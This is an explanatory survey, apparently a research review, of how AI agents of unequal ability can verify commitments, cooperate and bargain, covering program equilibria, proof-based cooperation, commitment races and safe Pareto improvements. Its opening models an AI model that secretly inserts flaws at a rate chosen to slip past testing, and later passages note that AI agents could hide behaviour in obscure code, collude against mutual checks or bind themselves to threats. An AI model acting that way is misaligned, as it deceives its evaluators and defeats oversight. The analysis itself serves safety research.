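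Suppose the assistant values only the flaws it introduces in real use. Its best strategy is to defect in about one in 1,001 tasks. This gives it about a 37 percent chance of passing all the tests, and if it passes, it introduces about ten flaws, compared with 10,000 if there were no tests. If the number of tests doubled, it would defect half as often, so its chance of passing would stay at about 37 percent, but the expected number of flaws after passing would fall to five.

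The assistant behaves very differently if it also values doing the work properly. With 1,000 tests, it never defects if it values a properly completed task even a thousandth as much as a flaw, because it would lose more from the higher risk of failing the tests than it would gain from the flaws. Here the company always runs the tests, so unlike Alice, it is never tempted to save money by trusting the assistant without testing it.

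*Friend or Foe* (2025) summarises a 2024 result by Eric Chen, Alexis Ghersengorin and Sami Petersen. They show that an evaluator can achieve the best possible outcome by running enough tests that the AI cannot recognise, because misaligned systems either reveal themselves or behave well to avoid detection. But the tests must cover the situations that matter, because an agent that faces several kinds of situation, as considered in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026), may behave well throughout in one kind to pass the tests and then misbehave in another.

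In most of this work, only one agent can simulate the other. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) explores how designers can choose how much each program reveals when programs can read each other. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), simulation can provably reduce the losses caused by mistrust, but researchers had not yet studied this with strategic agents in the real world.

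## Checking a commitment without being able to simulate it

A weaker agent may have the full text of a stronger agent's program but too little computing time to run it, so it needs another way to find out what the program will do. Game theorists study this problem through program games, in which each owner submits a program, and each program receives the other's text before choosing an action. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither owner would gain by submitting a different one.

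### Comparing the text

The simplest cooperative program for a single round of the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. McAfee described this program in 1984, Howard in 1988 and Tennenholtz in 2004. If both owners submit it, each gets 3. If only one owner submits it, it defects, and the other owner gets at most 1.

Even a weak agent can do this check, because it only has to read each character once, without understanding the program. But the stronger agent must submit a program that the weaker agent can also run, so its extra computing power gives it no advantage. Tennenholtz extended the idea to a folk theorem, which *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) restates. Programs that compare texts can sustain any payoffs that independent mixed strategies can produce, provided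 each agent gets at least its security level.

This check is brittle. In an interview, *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld points out that one extra space is enough to make two such programs defect against each other. They also defect if one is written as "if the programs are the same, cooperate, else defect" and the other as "if the programs differ, defect, else cooperate". Owners can agree on an exact text if they can talk beforehand, but they probably won't choose the same one if they write their programs separately. A program could also accept any text on a list, but its owner would have to know in advance which programs to include.

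Looser text checks are easier to fool. In one tournament, many programs looked for particular words in their opponent's code. Oesterheld recalls that the winner contained such words and defected anyway. Filan took part in a later tournament that limited programs' length and running time, and found simple text checks better than nothing.

### Cooperation by proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a more flexible program called FairBot. It cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, even if their code is written differently, and otherwise defects. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

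When two FairBots meet, each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Vladimir Slepnev showed that they cooperate. The proof uses Löb's theorem, which states that if a proof system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, it can prove the statement itself. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates and B the statement that the second does.

1. By the way the programs work, if A is provable, then B is true, and if B is provable, then A is true.
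2. If "A and B" is provable, then so is each part, and by step 1 both are true.
3. The proof system can carry out steps 1 and 2 itself, so by Löb's theorem it can prove "A and B".
4. Each FairBot finds this proof and cooperates.

This version of FairBot has unlimited time. *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (Critch, 2019) proves a version of the theorem for agents with limited resources. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) applies this result to a FairBot that searches only proofs of up to k characters. Two such FairBots cooperate with each other if k is large enough. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer scientists what the two programs would do, around 95 percent guessed that both would defect.

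The two budgets need not be equal, but both must pass a threshold. Ten characters are too few to prove anything useful, even that a program written to always defect will defect. A billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, is plenty for that. A FairBot with a budget of ten characters cannot prove that any partner will cooperate, so it defects against everyone. A stronger FairBot cannot prove that this partner will cooperate, because it won't, so the stronger one defects too and both get 1.

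The result is different if the weaker agent cooperates by default. Critch and colleagues also describe a counterpart to FairBot, called the trusting program here, that cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other agent will defect.

| Weaker agent's program | Stronger agent's program | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FairBot, tiny budget | FairBot, large budget | Both defect |
| FairBot, large budget | FairBot, large budget | Both cooperate |
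| Trusting program, tiny budget | Trusting program, large budget | Both cooperate |
| Trusting program, large budget | Trusting program, large budget | Both defect |
| Trusting program, tiny budget | Always-defect | Weaker gets 0, stronger gets 4 |

A trusting program cooperates unless it can prove that the other program will defect. Two such programs with large computing budgets both defect, because Löb's theorem applies to defection as well as cooperation. With a tiny budget, the weaker program finds no proof and cooperates with everyone, so the stronger agent's owner can exploit it by submitting a program that always defects. A weak agent that relies on proofs should therefore defect by default.

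In November 2026, *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* settled an open problem for the case of equal budgets by showing that when FairBot meets the trusting program, FairBot defects and the trusting program cooperates. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length, so the two programs' searches succeed or fail together, and the programs take opposite actions. FairBot must be the one that defects, because no program can exploit it.

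Very unequal budgets can turn this into mutual cooperation. If the trusting program can search only proofs of up to ten characters, it is easy to prove that the program will find nothing and therefore cooperate. A FairBot with a large budget finds that proof and cooperates too.

Proving that a search for a proof fails may take a longer proof than any the search covers. Consider a program that searches for a proof, of up to k characters, that it will defect. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. No such proof can exist, because the program would find it and cooperate, making it false. The program therefore defects, but no proof of up to k characters shows this. How much longer a proof of failure must be in general is an open question. A much stronger agent may thus be able to predict what a weaker one does after an unsuccessful search, while the weaker agent cannot do the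 same. A stronger agent that wants a weaker one to trust it should therefore make its cooperation depend on finding something rather than on a search failing.

Searching blindly for a proof is hopeless even for the stronger agent. With an alphabet of 30 symbols, there are about 5 × 10¹⁴⁷ strings of 100 characters, and each additional character multiplies the number by 30. Practical proof programs therefore use rules of thumb to guide the search.

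### Programs that simulate each other

If two programs each simulate the other to predict its action, the simulations never end. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solves this with a program that has a small probability ε of cooperating without simulating. Otherwise, it simulates the other program's response to it and copies that action. When two such programs meet, each simulation starts another until one program cooperates without simulating. The program that simulated it copies this, and so on back to the original programs, so both cooperate. Oesterheld compares the program to tit-for-tat.

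Suppose the partner cooperates with probability p. The program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p, and with the payoffs used above, the partner averages

1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)p.

This payoff rises with p as long as ε is below 2/3, so the partner does best by always cooperating. The limit matches the one for permanent punishment in a repeated game, where agents must value the next round at least a third as much as the current one.

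An agent with little computing time can choose a larger ε, but this makes it easier to exploit. If both programs use the same ε, the figures are:

| ε | Average number of nested simulations | Games that need ten or more | Average payoff against always-defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 | 90% | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 35% | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.5 |

How much computation each simulation takes depends on the program the stronger agent submits, not on how powerful that agent is. A weak agent can easily run Oesterheld's short program, but it may not finish even one simulation of a huge neural network. In that case, if the weaker agent defects when it runs out of time and ε is 0.01, it cooperates in 1 percent of games, and a stronger agent that simulates and copies it cooperates in about 2 percent.

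*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that Oesterheld's program and FairBot cooperate with each other. But this helps the weaker agent little if it is the one simulating, because it would have to run FairBot's entire proof search.

With three agents, each program has to simulate two others, so the number of simulations can grow without end. Cooper and colleagues avoid this by giving all the programs the same random numbers, which set the number of levels of simulation. Each program then simulates every program, including itself, at all the lower levels. If the programs follow this procedure literally, three agents with ten levels need 4¹⁰ runs, or about a million, for each agent's decision. Sharing results between simulations would greatly reduce that number.

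### A simulation that both agents watch

*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) proposes that the agents watch one simulation together instead of each running its own. A device simulates their whole encounter and shows them the result before they act. The simulated agents have such a device too, as do the agents in their simulation, and so on. At each level, the device refuses to simulate with a small probability, say 1 percent, and the agents at that level must act immediately. Only the real agents' actions affect anyone's payoff.

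The simulated agents need a device of their own. If there were only a single simulation, agents that had just watched it would know that they were real and that nobody would react to what they did next, so they would defect.

With nested simulations, an agent never knows whether it is real. Suppose each agent defects if it has seen a defection at a lower level and cooperates otherwise. An agent that has seen only cooperation has a 1 percent chance of being real. If it is real, defecting gains it 1 point. If it is simulated, its defection causes the agents at every level above to defect, and its real counterpart gets 1 point instead of 3. Defecting therefore changes its expected payoff by 0.01 × 1 − 0.99 × 2 = −1.97.

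Kovařík and colleagues prove that this arrangement is strategically equivalent to an endlessly repeated game:

1. The deepest simulation finishes first, so it corresponds to the first round. The real encounter corresponds to the last.
2. Only the last round affects payoffs, but the agents do not know which round that is.
3. If the device simulates with probability p, the chance that the real encounter comes after exactly k simulations is pᵏ(1 − p).
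4. An agent that values each round at p times the one before gives the same relative weights to the rounds of a repeated game.

The folk theorem therefore applies, so unfair agreements are possible. For example, one agent could threaten to defect unless the other accepts being exploited whenever the number of simulations below them is divisible by ten.

Both sides have to opt in, because the device can simulate an agent only if its owner supplies the program. Owners will presumably do so only if they expect a better result than they would get without the device. This rules out agreements that leave either side worse off but does not ensure an equal split of the gain.

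If a third party runs the device, the weaker agent needs little computing power, since it only has to watch. Both sides must trust the third party, which has to run the stronger agent's program about 100 times on average. The number of levels also can't have a known maximum. If it did, agents that saw the maximum number of simulations would know they were real and would defect. Agents at every lower level would then defect too, by backward induction.

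A large difference in ability creates another problem. Kovařík and colleagues consider the objection that a capable enough agent could always find an experiment that reveals whether it is in a simulation.

### Checking a proof instead of finding one

A weaker agent has to see the part of a stronger agent's program that determines the action, but it does not have to understand the whole program. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* proves that if both owners can make their programs take any action without changing what the other side observes, the only pure-strategy equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection.

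The stronger agent can supply a proof that it will keep its commitment. Finding a proof can take exponential time, but Critch and colleagues assume that checking one takes time proportional to its length. If two FairBots start their proof search with the proof of their own cooperation, they finish in a fraction of a second.

Suppose the stronger agent chooses its actions with a neural network that the weaker agent cannot run. The weaker agent's owner submits a short program, the checker, which cooperates only if it receives a valid proof that the other program will cooperate with it. The stronger agent's owner adds a final step to its own program. If the other program is the checker, word for word, this step cooperates whatever the network recommends. Otherwise it follows the network. The proof then runs as follows:

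1. The network performs a fixed number of operations and can only make a recommendation, so the program always reaches its final step.
2. The other program is the checker, so the final step ignores the recommendation.
3. The program therefore cooperates.

A formal version would be longer, but it would not need the values of the network's parameters. The checker only has to examine the code around the network. If the stronger agent's owner removes the final step and the program defects, no valid proof of cooperation exists, so the checker defects too. If the weaker agent's owner replaces the checker with a program that defects, the final step no longer applies and the network can recommend defection.

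The stronger agent has to write its program so that such a proof exists. Critch and colleagues note that FairBot does not reward a cooperative partner whose "spaghetti code" it cannot analyse. *some constructions for proof based cooperation without loeb* describes arrangements in which the two sides prove different things. In one, the first agent tries to prove that if it cooperates, the other will too, while the second tries to prove only that the first will cooperate. This works only if the second agent knows that the first never cooperates for reasons it cannot verify.

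AI systems can already write long proofs that a simple program can check. For *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of code for the proof checker Lean in about two months. The researchers did not have to trust the agents, because Lean's small core program verified every theorem.

### Sending a simpler machine

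The stronger agent can also let a simple program act in its place. If Alice cannot run any part of Bobble's assistant, Bobble could put the account under the control of a program that carries out the assistant's investment orders and pays out only to Alice and Bobble, in the agreed shares. The assistant still does the difficult work but cannot take the money.

Alice can read two rules without a programmer, so she and Bobble get $25,000 each. This is $8,750 more than she averaged when she could simulate the assistant for $7,000. She still has to check that this program really controls the account and that the investment orders cannot be a hidden way to pay Bobble.

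In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the stronger agent could send the two-state machine that punishes defection forever, which even a very weak agent can read. But sending a readable machine also makes the stronger agent the leader, so it could send the blackmail machine instead.

This method works best when the temptation to cheat lies in one simple step, such as a payment. If the stronger agent could do harm at any point in a complicated task, a machine simple enough for the weaker agent to check might be unable to do the task.

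### Tests with visible programs

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can predict a program's behaviour from its code. They gave the models the code for 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. In a harder version, they replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings.

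| Model | Original code, answering at once | Original code, reasoning first | Meaningless names, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 56.4% | 75.1% | 65.6% |
| Mistral Small (24B) | 40.2% | 79.7% | 73.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| o4-mini | – | 87.6% | 84.2% |

Time to reason made up for much of the small models' disadvantage. Unhelpful names in the code lowered the smallest model's accuracy by 9.5 percentage points and o4-mini's by only 3.4, so a stronger agent may be able to hide more from a weak reader by making its code hard to follow. The models were also less accurate at predicting programs that use random numbers. More recent models would probably score higher, but even predictions that are 88 percent accurate are far less reliable than a checked proof.

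Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of one model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other for ten rounds. Between rounds, each copy saw its opponent's previous program and rewrote its own. The programs could also read the opponent's current code during play, but they did this much less after the first round. Even so, 90.1 percent of the later programs showed some reaction to the opponent's previous one. The models were mostly checking their opponent's code between rounds instead of during play, which is possible only if the agents meet repeatedly.

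Copies told to deceive did not score much higher than their opponents. In an evolutionary simulation based on these scores, populations of cooperative agents and populations of deceptive agents were both stable in the prisoner's dilemma. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, agents told only to maximise their payoff took over.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* reports a similar simulation with eight fixed programs, including FairBot and the trusting program. When the programs could read each other fully, every simulated population ended in complete cooperation. Giving them less information about each other generally reduced cooperation. The researchers see this partly as a warning, because AI agents meant to check each other's work could use the same information to collude.

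Neither experiment covers very unequal agents. The eight programs all had the same proof budget, and Kimi K2 played only against itself.

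## Committing before or after working out what the other will do

In 2011, Vladimir Slepnev described a game in which the ability to simulate a partner is a handicap. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) retells it. A person and an AI agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each gets its own number in dollars, and otherwise both get nothing. The agent can fully simulate the person, who cannot simulate the agent. The person writes 9, and the agent foresees this and writes 1.

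The person's reasoning has four steps:

1. The agent will correctly predict any number the person writes.
2. It will treat that number as settled and write whichever number pays it most.
3. Against a 9, that number is 1, because 0 pays nothing and anything above 1 takes the sum past 10.
4. Writing 9 therefore brings the person $9. Writing 10 would be less safe, because the agent would get nothing whatever it wrote and would have no reason to choose 0.

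The person needs almost no computing power for this, only two correct beliefs about the agent. Soares and Fallenstein compare the person's position to a "first mover advantage" and find it unsatisfactory that better prediction can harm an agent. The blackmail Gilboa and Samet describe also works because the stronger agent predictably plays its best reply.

The second step is questionable because an agent that foresees a 9 does not have to write 1. If the agent always writes 5, a person who knows this will also write 5, since writing 9 would earn them nothing. A person who is unsure which kind of agent they face earns $5 by writing 5 against either kind, but earns $9 by writing 9 only if the agent adapts. Writing 9 is therefore better only if the person thinks the chance that the agent will adapt is greater than 5/9, or about 56 percent. But whenever someone writes 9 anyway, an agent that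 always writes 5 loses the dollar it could have had by writing 1.

### Agent simulates predictor

Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory, raises the same difficulty without a bargain. An agent can take only a closed box, or both that box and an open one containing $1,000. Before the agent chooses, a predictor puts $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty. If the predictor is reliable, agents that take only the closed box get $1,000,000, and those that take both get $1,000. Many decision theorists still recommend taking both, because the choice can no longer change what is in the closed box.

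In 2010 Gary Drescher proposed a version of Newcomb's problem called "agent simulates predictor", in which the predictor has much less computing power than the agent. The agent can run the predictor's program and learn whether the closed box is full. It then takes both boxes, because doing so is worth $1,000 more either way. The predictor cannot run the agent's program, but it can work out by general reasoning that the agent will take both boxes, so it leaves the closed box empty. An agent too weak to simulate the predictor might have taken only the closed box and received $1 million.

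A formal model makes it easier to judge whether the extra computing power causes the damage. Both sides in the model act on mathematical proofs. One side uses Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for whole numbers, and can search proofs of any length. The other uses ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, but can only search proofs up to some large length N. ZFC is the stronger system, and it can prove that everything Peano arithmetic proves about whole numbers is true. The agent looks for a proof that one of its actions brings $1,001,000, then for one that brings $1,000,000, and so on, and takes the first action for which it finds such a proof.

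| | Agent | Predictor | Agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| First case | ZFC, proofs up to length N | Peano arithmetic, any length | $1,000,000 |
| Second case | Peano arithmetic, any length | ZFC, proofs up to length N | $1,000 |

In the first case, the agent can't simulate the predictor, but it can prove that the prediction will match its action. If Peano arithmetic proves that the agent takes one box, then the agent does take one box, because ZFC can show that such proofs are reliable. Conversely, the agent's program finishes in limited time, so if the agent takes one box, Peano arithmetic can prove it by tracing the program step by step. The agent therefore proves that taking one box brings $1,000,000. It finds no proof that any action brings more, so it takes one box, as the predictor foresaw.

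In the second case, the agent can trace the predictor's program to the end. If the closed box is full, the agent proves that taking both boxes brings $1,001,000 and takes both. If the closed box is empty, the best outcome the agent can prove is $1,000 from taking both, so it takes both again. The predictor has a short proof that the agent will take both boxes either way, so it leaves the closed box empty.

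The agent in the first case knows that the prediction will be right without knowing what it is. The agent in the second case knows the prediction but cannot prove that the predictor is reliable, because Peano arithmetic cannot prove that ZFC is free of contradictions. One could argue that such an agent is right to take both boxes. The two cases swap both the axioms and the computing power, so they don't show that computing power alone makes the agent lose the million.

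In a version without proofs, however, the predictor learns from experience. After watching the agent play many rounds, it expects whatever the agent usually does. The box will then be full for an agent that always takes only that box, and empty for one that looks inside first and takes both. The outcome depends on the agent's policy, the rule for what it does after each thing it might learn.

### Choosing a policy before using the prediction

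Soares and Fallenstein use a blackmail case to explain the advantage of choosing a whole policy. A researcher with a copy of a trading agent's program can release a virus that will cost each of them at least $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million within a day. The researcher dislikes risk and will release the virus only if he can tell from the program that the agent would pay. An agent that decides after the release pays because losing $100 million is better than losing at least $150 million, so the researcher releases the virus. An agent that compares policies in advance chooses to refuse, because the researcher then won't release the virus and the agent loses nothing.

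Decision theorists call an agent updateless if it follows the policy that looked best before it learnt anything about its situation. An updateless agent could decide to write 5 in the number-writing game before it simulated the person, or to take one box in Drescher's problem before it simulated the predictor.

The agent must also recognise that its choice is linked to the other side's prediction. Suppose the researcher copied the program before the agent could change itself. An agent that counts only the causal effects of its choices would see no point in resolving to refuse, since the resolution cannot alter the copy. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that such an agent might pay $49 million to avoid being made to refuse. If it is sure that the copy would pay, it expects the virus to come anyway, and refusing would then cost it $50 million more than paying.

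*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski, 2017) turns the idea into a procedure for an agent with limited computing time. The agent first thinks for a short time and uses its rough beliefs to choose a policy for using the results of a much longer calculation. This works well against a predictor that has enough time to reproduce the short calculation but not the long one. When choosing its policy, the agent does not yet know the prediction but believes that the prediction will follow the policy, so it chooses to take one box. If the predictor fills the box whenever it is at least 95 percent sure that the agent will take only one, the agent can do slightly better by taking both boxes in just under 5 percent of cases, which is worth almost $50 on average.

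The difficulty is deciding how long to think before choosing. Suppose someone picks the trillionth digit of pi, without knowing what it is, and makes the agent an offer. If the digit is odd, they will ask the agent for $100. If it is even, they will give the agent $1,000, provided it would have paid in the other case. Before calculating the digit, the agent gives each case a probability of one half, so a policy of paying is worth $450 on average. Once it has calculated that the digit is odd, paying just loses $100. If the offer concerned the fifth digit, the agent would have to choose its policy before it knew that digit, when it hardly knew any mathematics, and it would probably choose badly in other respects too.

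Demski calls the procedure "just a dirty trick" because it requires the agent to stop thinking at the right moment but has no rule for choosing that moment. The agent must think long enough to form sensible beliefs, but not so long that it learns what it should have ignored. It is also locked into the policy it chooses, so if it later thinks of a better one, it can switch only if the first policy allows it.

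### Commitment races

Things get worse when both sides can do this. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) considers agents that choose actions entirely by their expected consequences. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat because, once it learns of the threat, giving in is the better option. It also makes threats whenever it expects the other to give in. Each agent therefore wants to commit before it finds out what the other has committed to.

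An agent moves second if it works out what its partner will commit to before making its own commitment, even if the partner won't commit until next year. A stronger agent is at particular risk of this, because even thinking about what a weaker partner would probably do amounts to a rough simulation. The weaker agent can more easily stay ignorant of what its partner will do, because it can't simulate the stronger agent.

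The game of chicken illustrates how much agents can lose when both may commit early. With Stone and Littman's payoffs, each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 3½ to the other's 1½. Suppose each agent either commits to defecting without looking at what the other does, or waits to see and then responds, and that two agents that both wait will cooperate. Committing is then better if the other agent is less than 50 percent likely to commit. If each commits half the time, neither has a reason to change. Both then defect in a quarter of games, and they average 2¼ each instead of the 3 they would get by cooperating.

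Agents that want only a fair deal can also come into conflict. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives both sides the same fraction of the most each could hope for. When they meet years later, they go to war.

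Suppose two agents have ten hours of computing time to divide. Each gains one point per hour, but A can use all ten hours and B can use only five. The Nash solution gives each agent five hours, because that split makes the product of their points as large as possible. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A 6⅔ hours and B 3⅓, which is two-thirds of the most each could use. If A has committed to the second rule and B to the first, together they demand 11⅔ hours, more than the ten available. Both would do far better under either rule than in a fight.

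Kokotajlo argues that even AI systems clever enough to foresee this problem will weigh the benefits of thinking longer against those of committing sooner. The benefits of committing sooner will lead them to commit with less understanding than they could have had, though he is not certain that the problem is a big one. Threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today, but they may be more common among AI systems. An AI system might permanently bind itself to carry out a threat by editing its code, which people can't do. Some AI systems may also be harder to retaliate against than people, or may care less about their reputation. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* likewise treats credible commitment as a dual-use ability, since it supports trust but also makes extortion and brinkmanship easier.

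### Whether capable agents would avoid the race

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that agents need not rush to commit. An agent has to commit before it reads the other's commitment, but it can delay reading for as long as it likes. Both sides can therefore think carefully, avoid simulating each other, and each commit to a moderate demand with a graduated punishment.

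Suppose each side demands 51 percent of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49 percent, plus half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51. Each punishment shrinks the other side's share and so increases the punishment it imposes in return, but the shares settle at 47 percent each. Without the extra half-point penalty, an agent could safely demand 70 percent. It would get 70 if the other asked for only 30, and 49 otherwise, which is the most it could have had anyway.

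In general, if both sides demand d percent under these rules, each ends up with 200 − 3d:

| Each side demands | Each side ends up with |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 51% | 47% |
| 55% | 35% |
| 60% | 20% |

Small misjudgements are therefore affordable, but two agents that each demand 60 percent lose most of the pie.

Within days, the proposal's author found what might be a fatal flaw. An agent could add an exception to its commitment, giving in to any opponent that made an unconditional demand before that opponent could have known of the exception. The exception seems harmless, because it cannot encourage anyone who doesn't know about it. But if agents reason this way, the ones that blindly make extreme demands win, and the race resumes. The author still thinks that graduated punishments would keep a small overlap from turning into a disaster.

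A commenter on the proposal was optimistic for a different reason. If owners often send unyielding machines to avoid negotiating, others will come to suspect every such machine and refuse its demands. The refusal is aimed at the owner, and it makes sending the machine less profitable. This works only if the owner can foresee the refusal, at least roughly.

Updateless agents, which already act as they would have wanted to commit, can still face this problem. Becoming updateless is itself a very broad commitment, as Kokotajlo points out. An updateless agent does what looks best from its initial beliefs. If it starts out fairly sure that others will give in, it will make an aggressive demand and stick to it even after learning that the other agent has done the same. Two updateless agents with different initial beliefs may therefore fail to coordinate in the same way as the two agents with different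 ideas of fairness.

An agent cannot avoid this by learning everything first and then deciding what to use. If that decision depends on what it has learnt about its partner, the partner can exploit the dependence; otherwise, the agent might as well have fixed its policy beforehand. Every agent therefore has to weigh the benefits of information against the benefits of not reacting to it, and highly capable agents have no obvious reason to all settle on the same compromise. Evolutionary pressure could favour either committing early or adapting, because agents that commit early sometimes end up in ruinous conflicts, while agents that always adapt keep losing resources to those that don't.

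An agent might still be able to learn the other side's move safely if it makes greedy demands unprofitable. It decides what outcome would be fair and answers any greedier demand so that the other side averages slightly less than the fair amount. In the number-writing game, an agent that regards 5 as fair could answer a 9 by writing 1 half the time and 5 the other half. The person would then average $4.50, less than the $5 they would get by writing 5. The agent would average 50 cents, better than the nothing it would get by always refusing. It can simulate the person freely, because nothing it learns will change this rule.

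This reduces the conflict between two notions of fairness but does not remove it. It also deters only a person who knows the rule. Someone who cannot simulate the agent must learn the rule another way, such as through the proofs of commitment described in the previous section.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Another approach leaves the agents' demands as they are but makes clashes between those demands less damaging. It uses a safe Pareto improvement, which is a change to the way agents bargain that leaves each of them at least as well off, whatever they would otherwise have done. The agents do not have to agree on what is fair, or even on what would happen without the change.

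Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give an example based on chicken. Each agent can dare or swerve. The second agent can also concede, which gives the first agent 8 and itself 0 whatever the first does. It would never concede of its own accord, because swerving always pays it more. The agents now agree to announce "dare" or "swerve" at the same moment, as a mere signal, and commit to actions and payments that depend on the two announcements:

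| First agent, second agent | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs under the agreement | What they actually do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare, dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Both dare with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve |
| Dare, swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Second concedes, first pays it 3 |
| Swerve, dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Second concedes, first pays it 5 |
| Swerve, swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Second concedes, first pays it 4 |

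Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2½, so an agent's best choice, given what it expects the other to do, stays the same. With or without the agreement, an agent does better to dare if it thinks the other is less than one-sixth likely to dare. If each agent expects to dare while the other swerves, they could never agree on a compromise such as tossing a coin for who gives way. But both can accept this agreement, because an agent that is right about winning still gets 5 and every other result improves.

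The argument assumes that agents play two games the same way if the games have the same strategic structure. It also requires an outcome the agents would normally leave unused, such as the concession here, or another way to create a surplus. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that payments between the agents make improvements possible in many more games. If the agents can also sell an outsider a contract whose value depends on their announcements, improvements exist in nearly every game that is not pure conflict. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) extends the idea to a third party who must choose which game two others will play and cannot predict which equilibrium they will reach.

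The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation concerned with conflict between AI systems, published its *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* in April 2026. The agenda starts from two AI systems that can each bind a successor to demand 60 percent of some resource. If it takes time to verify a commitment, both may bind their successors before either sees that the other has. Each could instead promise to withdraw its demand if it clashes with the other's, but a partner that knew of this promise would demand more.

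The agenda describes two kinds of remedy. The first is a surrogate goal, where an agent starts to care about something harmless so that others threaten that instead. For example, an agent might become as ready to give in to threats against a worthless file as to threats against a data centre. A blackmailer who finds the file easier to attack will threaten the file, and if the agent refuses, only the file is lost. The second is a renegotiation program, which makes the same demands as before. If these lead to conflict and the other side also has such a program, both programs propose less destructive outcomes and accept one that both proposed.

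The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* summarises a 2024 result by Anthony DiGiovanni, Jesse Clifton and Nicolas Macé about agents that can read each other's programs. Under certain assumptions, each agent has reason to adopt a kind of renegotiation that leaves it no worse off than if it had accepted the other's demand. Two agents that both demanded 60 percent would then get at least 40 percent each, compared with 20 percent under the graduated punishments above. To avoid rewarding greed, an agent offers its partner no more than the partner would have got by giving in.

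These measures don't make the split more equal. The Center on Long-Term Risk sees it as an advantage that they preserve each side's bargaining power, because neither side then has to fear being exploited if it takes part. In the number-writing game, such an agreement could save some of the money when the two numbers add up to more than 10, but it wouldn't help an agent that writes 1 after foreseeing that the other will write 9.

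Agents may also demand more once they know that conflict will do less harm, much as insured drivers may take more risks. A partner that expects this will refuse to take part unless it can see that the demands haven't risen. A surrogate goal may work only if the agent adopts it before making any other bargaining commitments, because an agent that sets its demands after adopting the goal still has a stake in the threats those demands provoke. An AI system that commits to something else too early could therefore permanently lose the option of using a surrogate goal. So could one whose developers forbid it to change its values without human approval, if a conflict left nobody able to give that approval.

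The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but is not confident enough to rely on this. In April it found that current models mostly reason poorly about these improvements, even when given a lot of context. According to its *Summer Update 2026* (2026), its researchers have begun to test whether models make commitments that unwisely rule out such improvements, and are building a benchmark of how well models understand them. Anthropic (2026) has a broader test of 407 questions about situations in which others can predict a model's behaviour or in which the model deals with near copies of itself. A further 130 questions measure which decision theory a model favours, which could affect whether it looks at its partner's commitment before making its own.

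## Bargaining between AI agents of unequal ability

Binding commitments and shared programs are still rare. Most AI agents that bargain exchange offers and can change or withdraw them until they agree. Game theorists have studied this kind of bargaining since the 1950s, and their main formulas do not include computational power.

### What theory predicts

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) gives the example of a seller who could sell a bag of rice elsewhere for $1 and a buyer who could get the same rice elsewhere for $2. These alternatives are their outside options, and both do better by trading at any price in between. Under the Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash proposed in 1950, they trade at the price p that maximizes the product of their gains, (p − 1)(2 − p), which is $1.50. If another customer offers the seller $1.40, the price rises to $1.70.

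Nash proved that only this rule meets four conditions. It produces an agreement that cannot be improved for one agent without making another worse off, and it treats agents in identical positions alike. The result also stays the same if payoffs are expressed in different units, or if agreements that the agents would not have chosen anyway are removed.

Nash's solution does not model the bargaining process. In Rubinstein's alternating-offers model of 1982, agents A and B take turns proposing how to split a pie, and each values a share received one round later at a fraction δ of its value now. Let x be A's share when A proposes and y be B's share when B proposes.

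1. When A proposes, it has to offer B only as much as waiting a round is worth to B, so x = 1 − δ_B·y.
2. By the same reasoning, y = 1 − δ_A·x.
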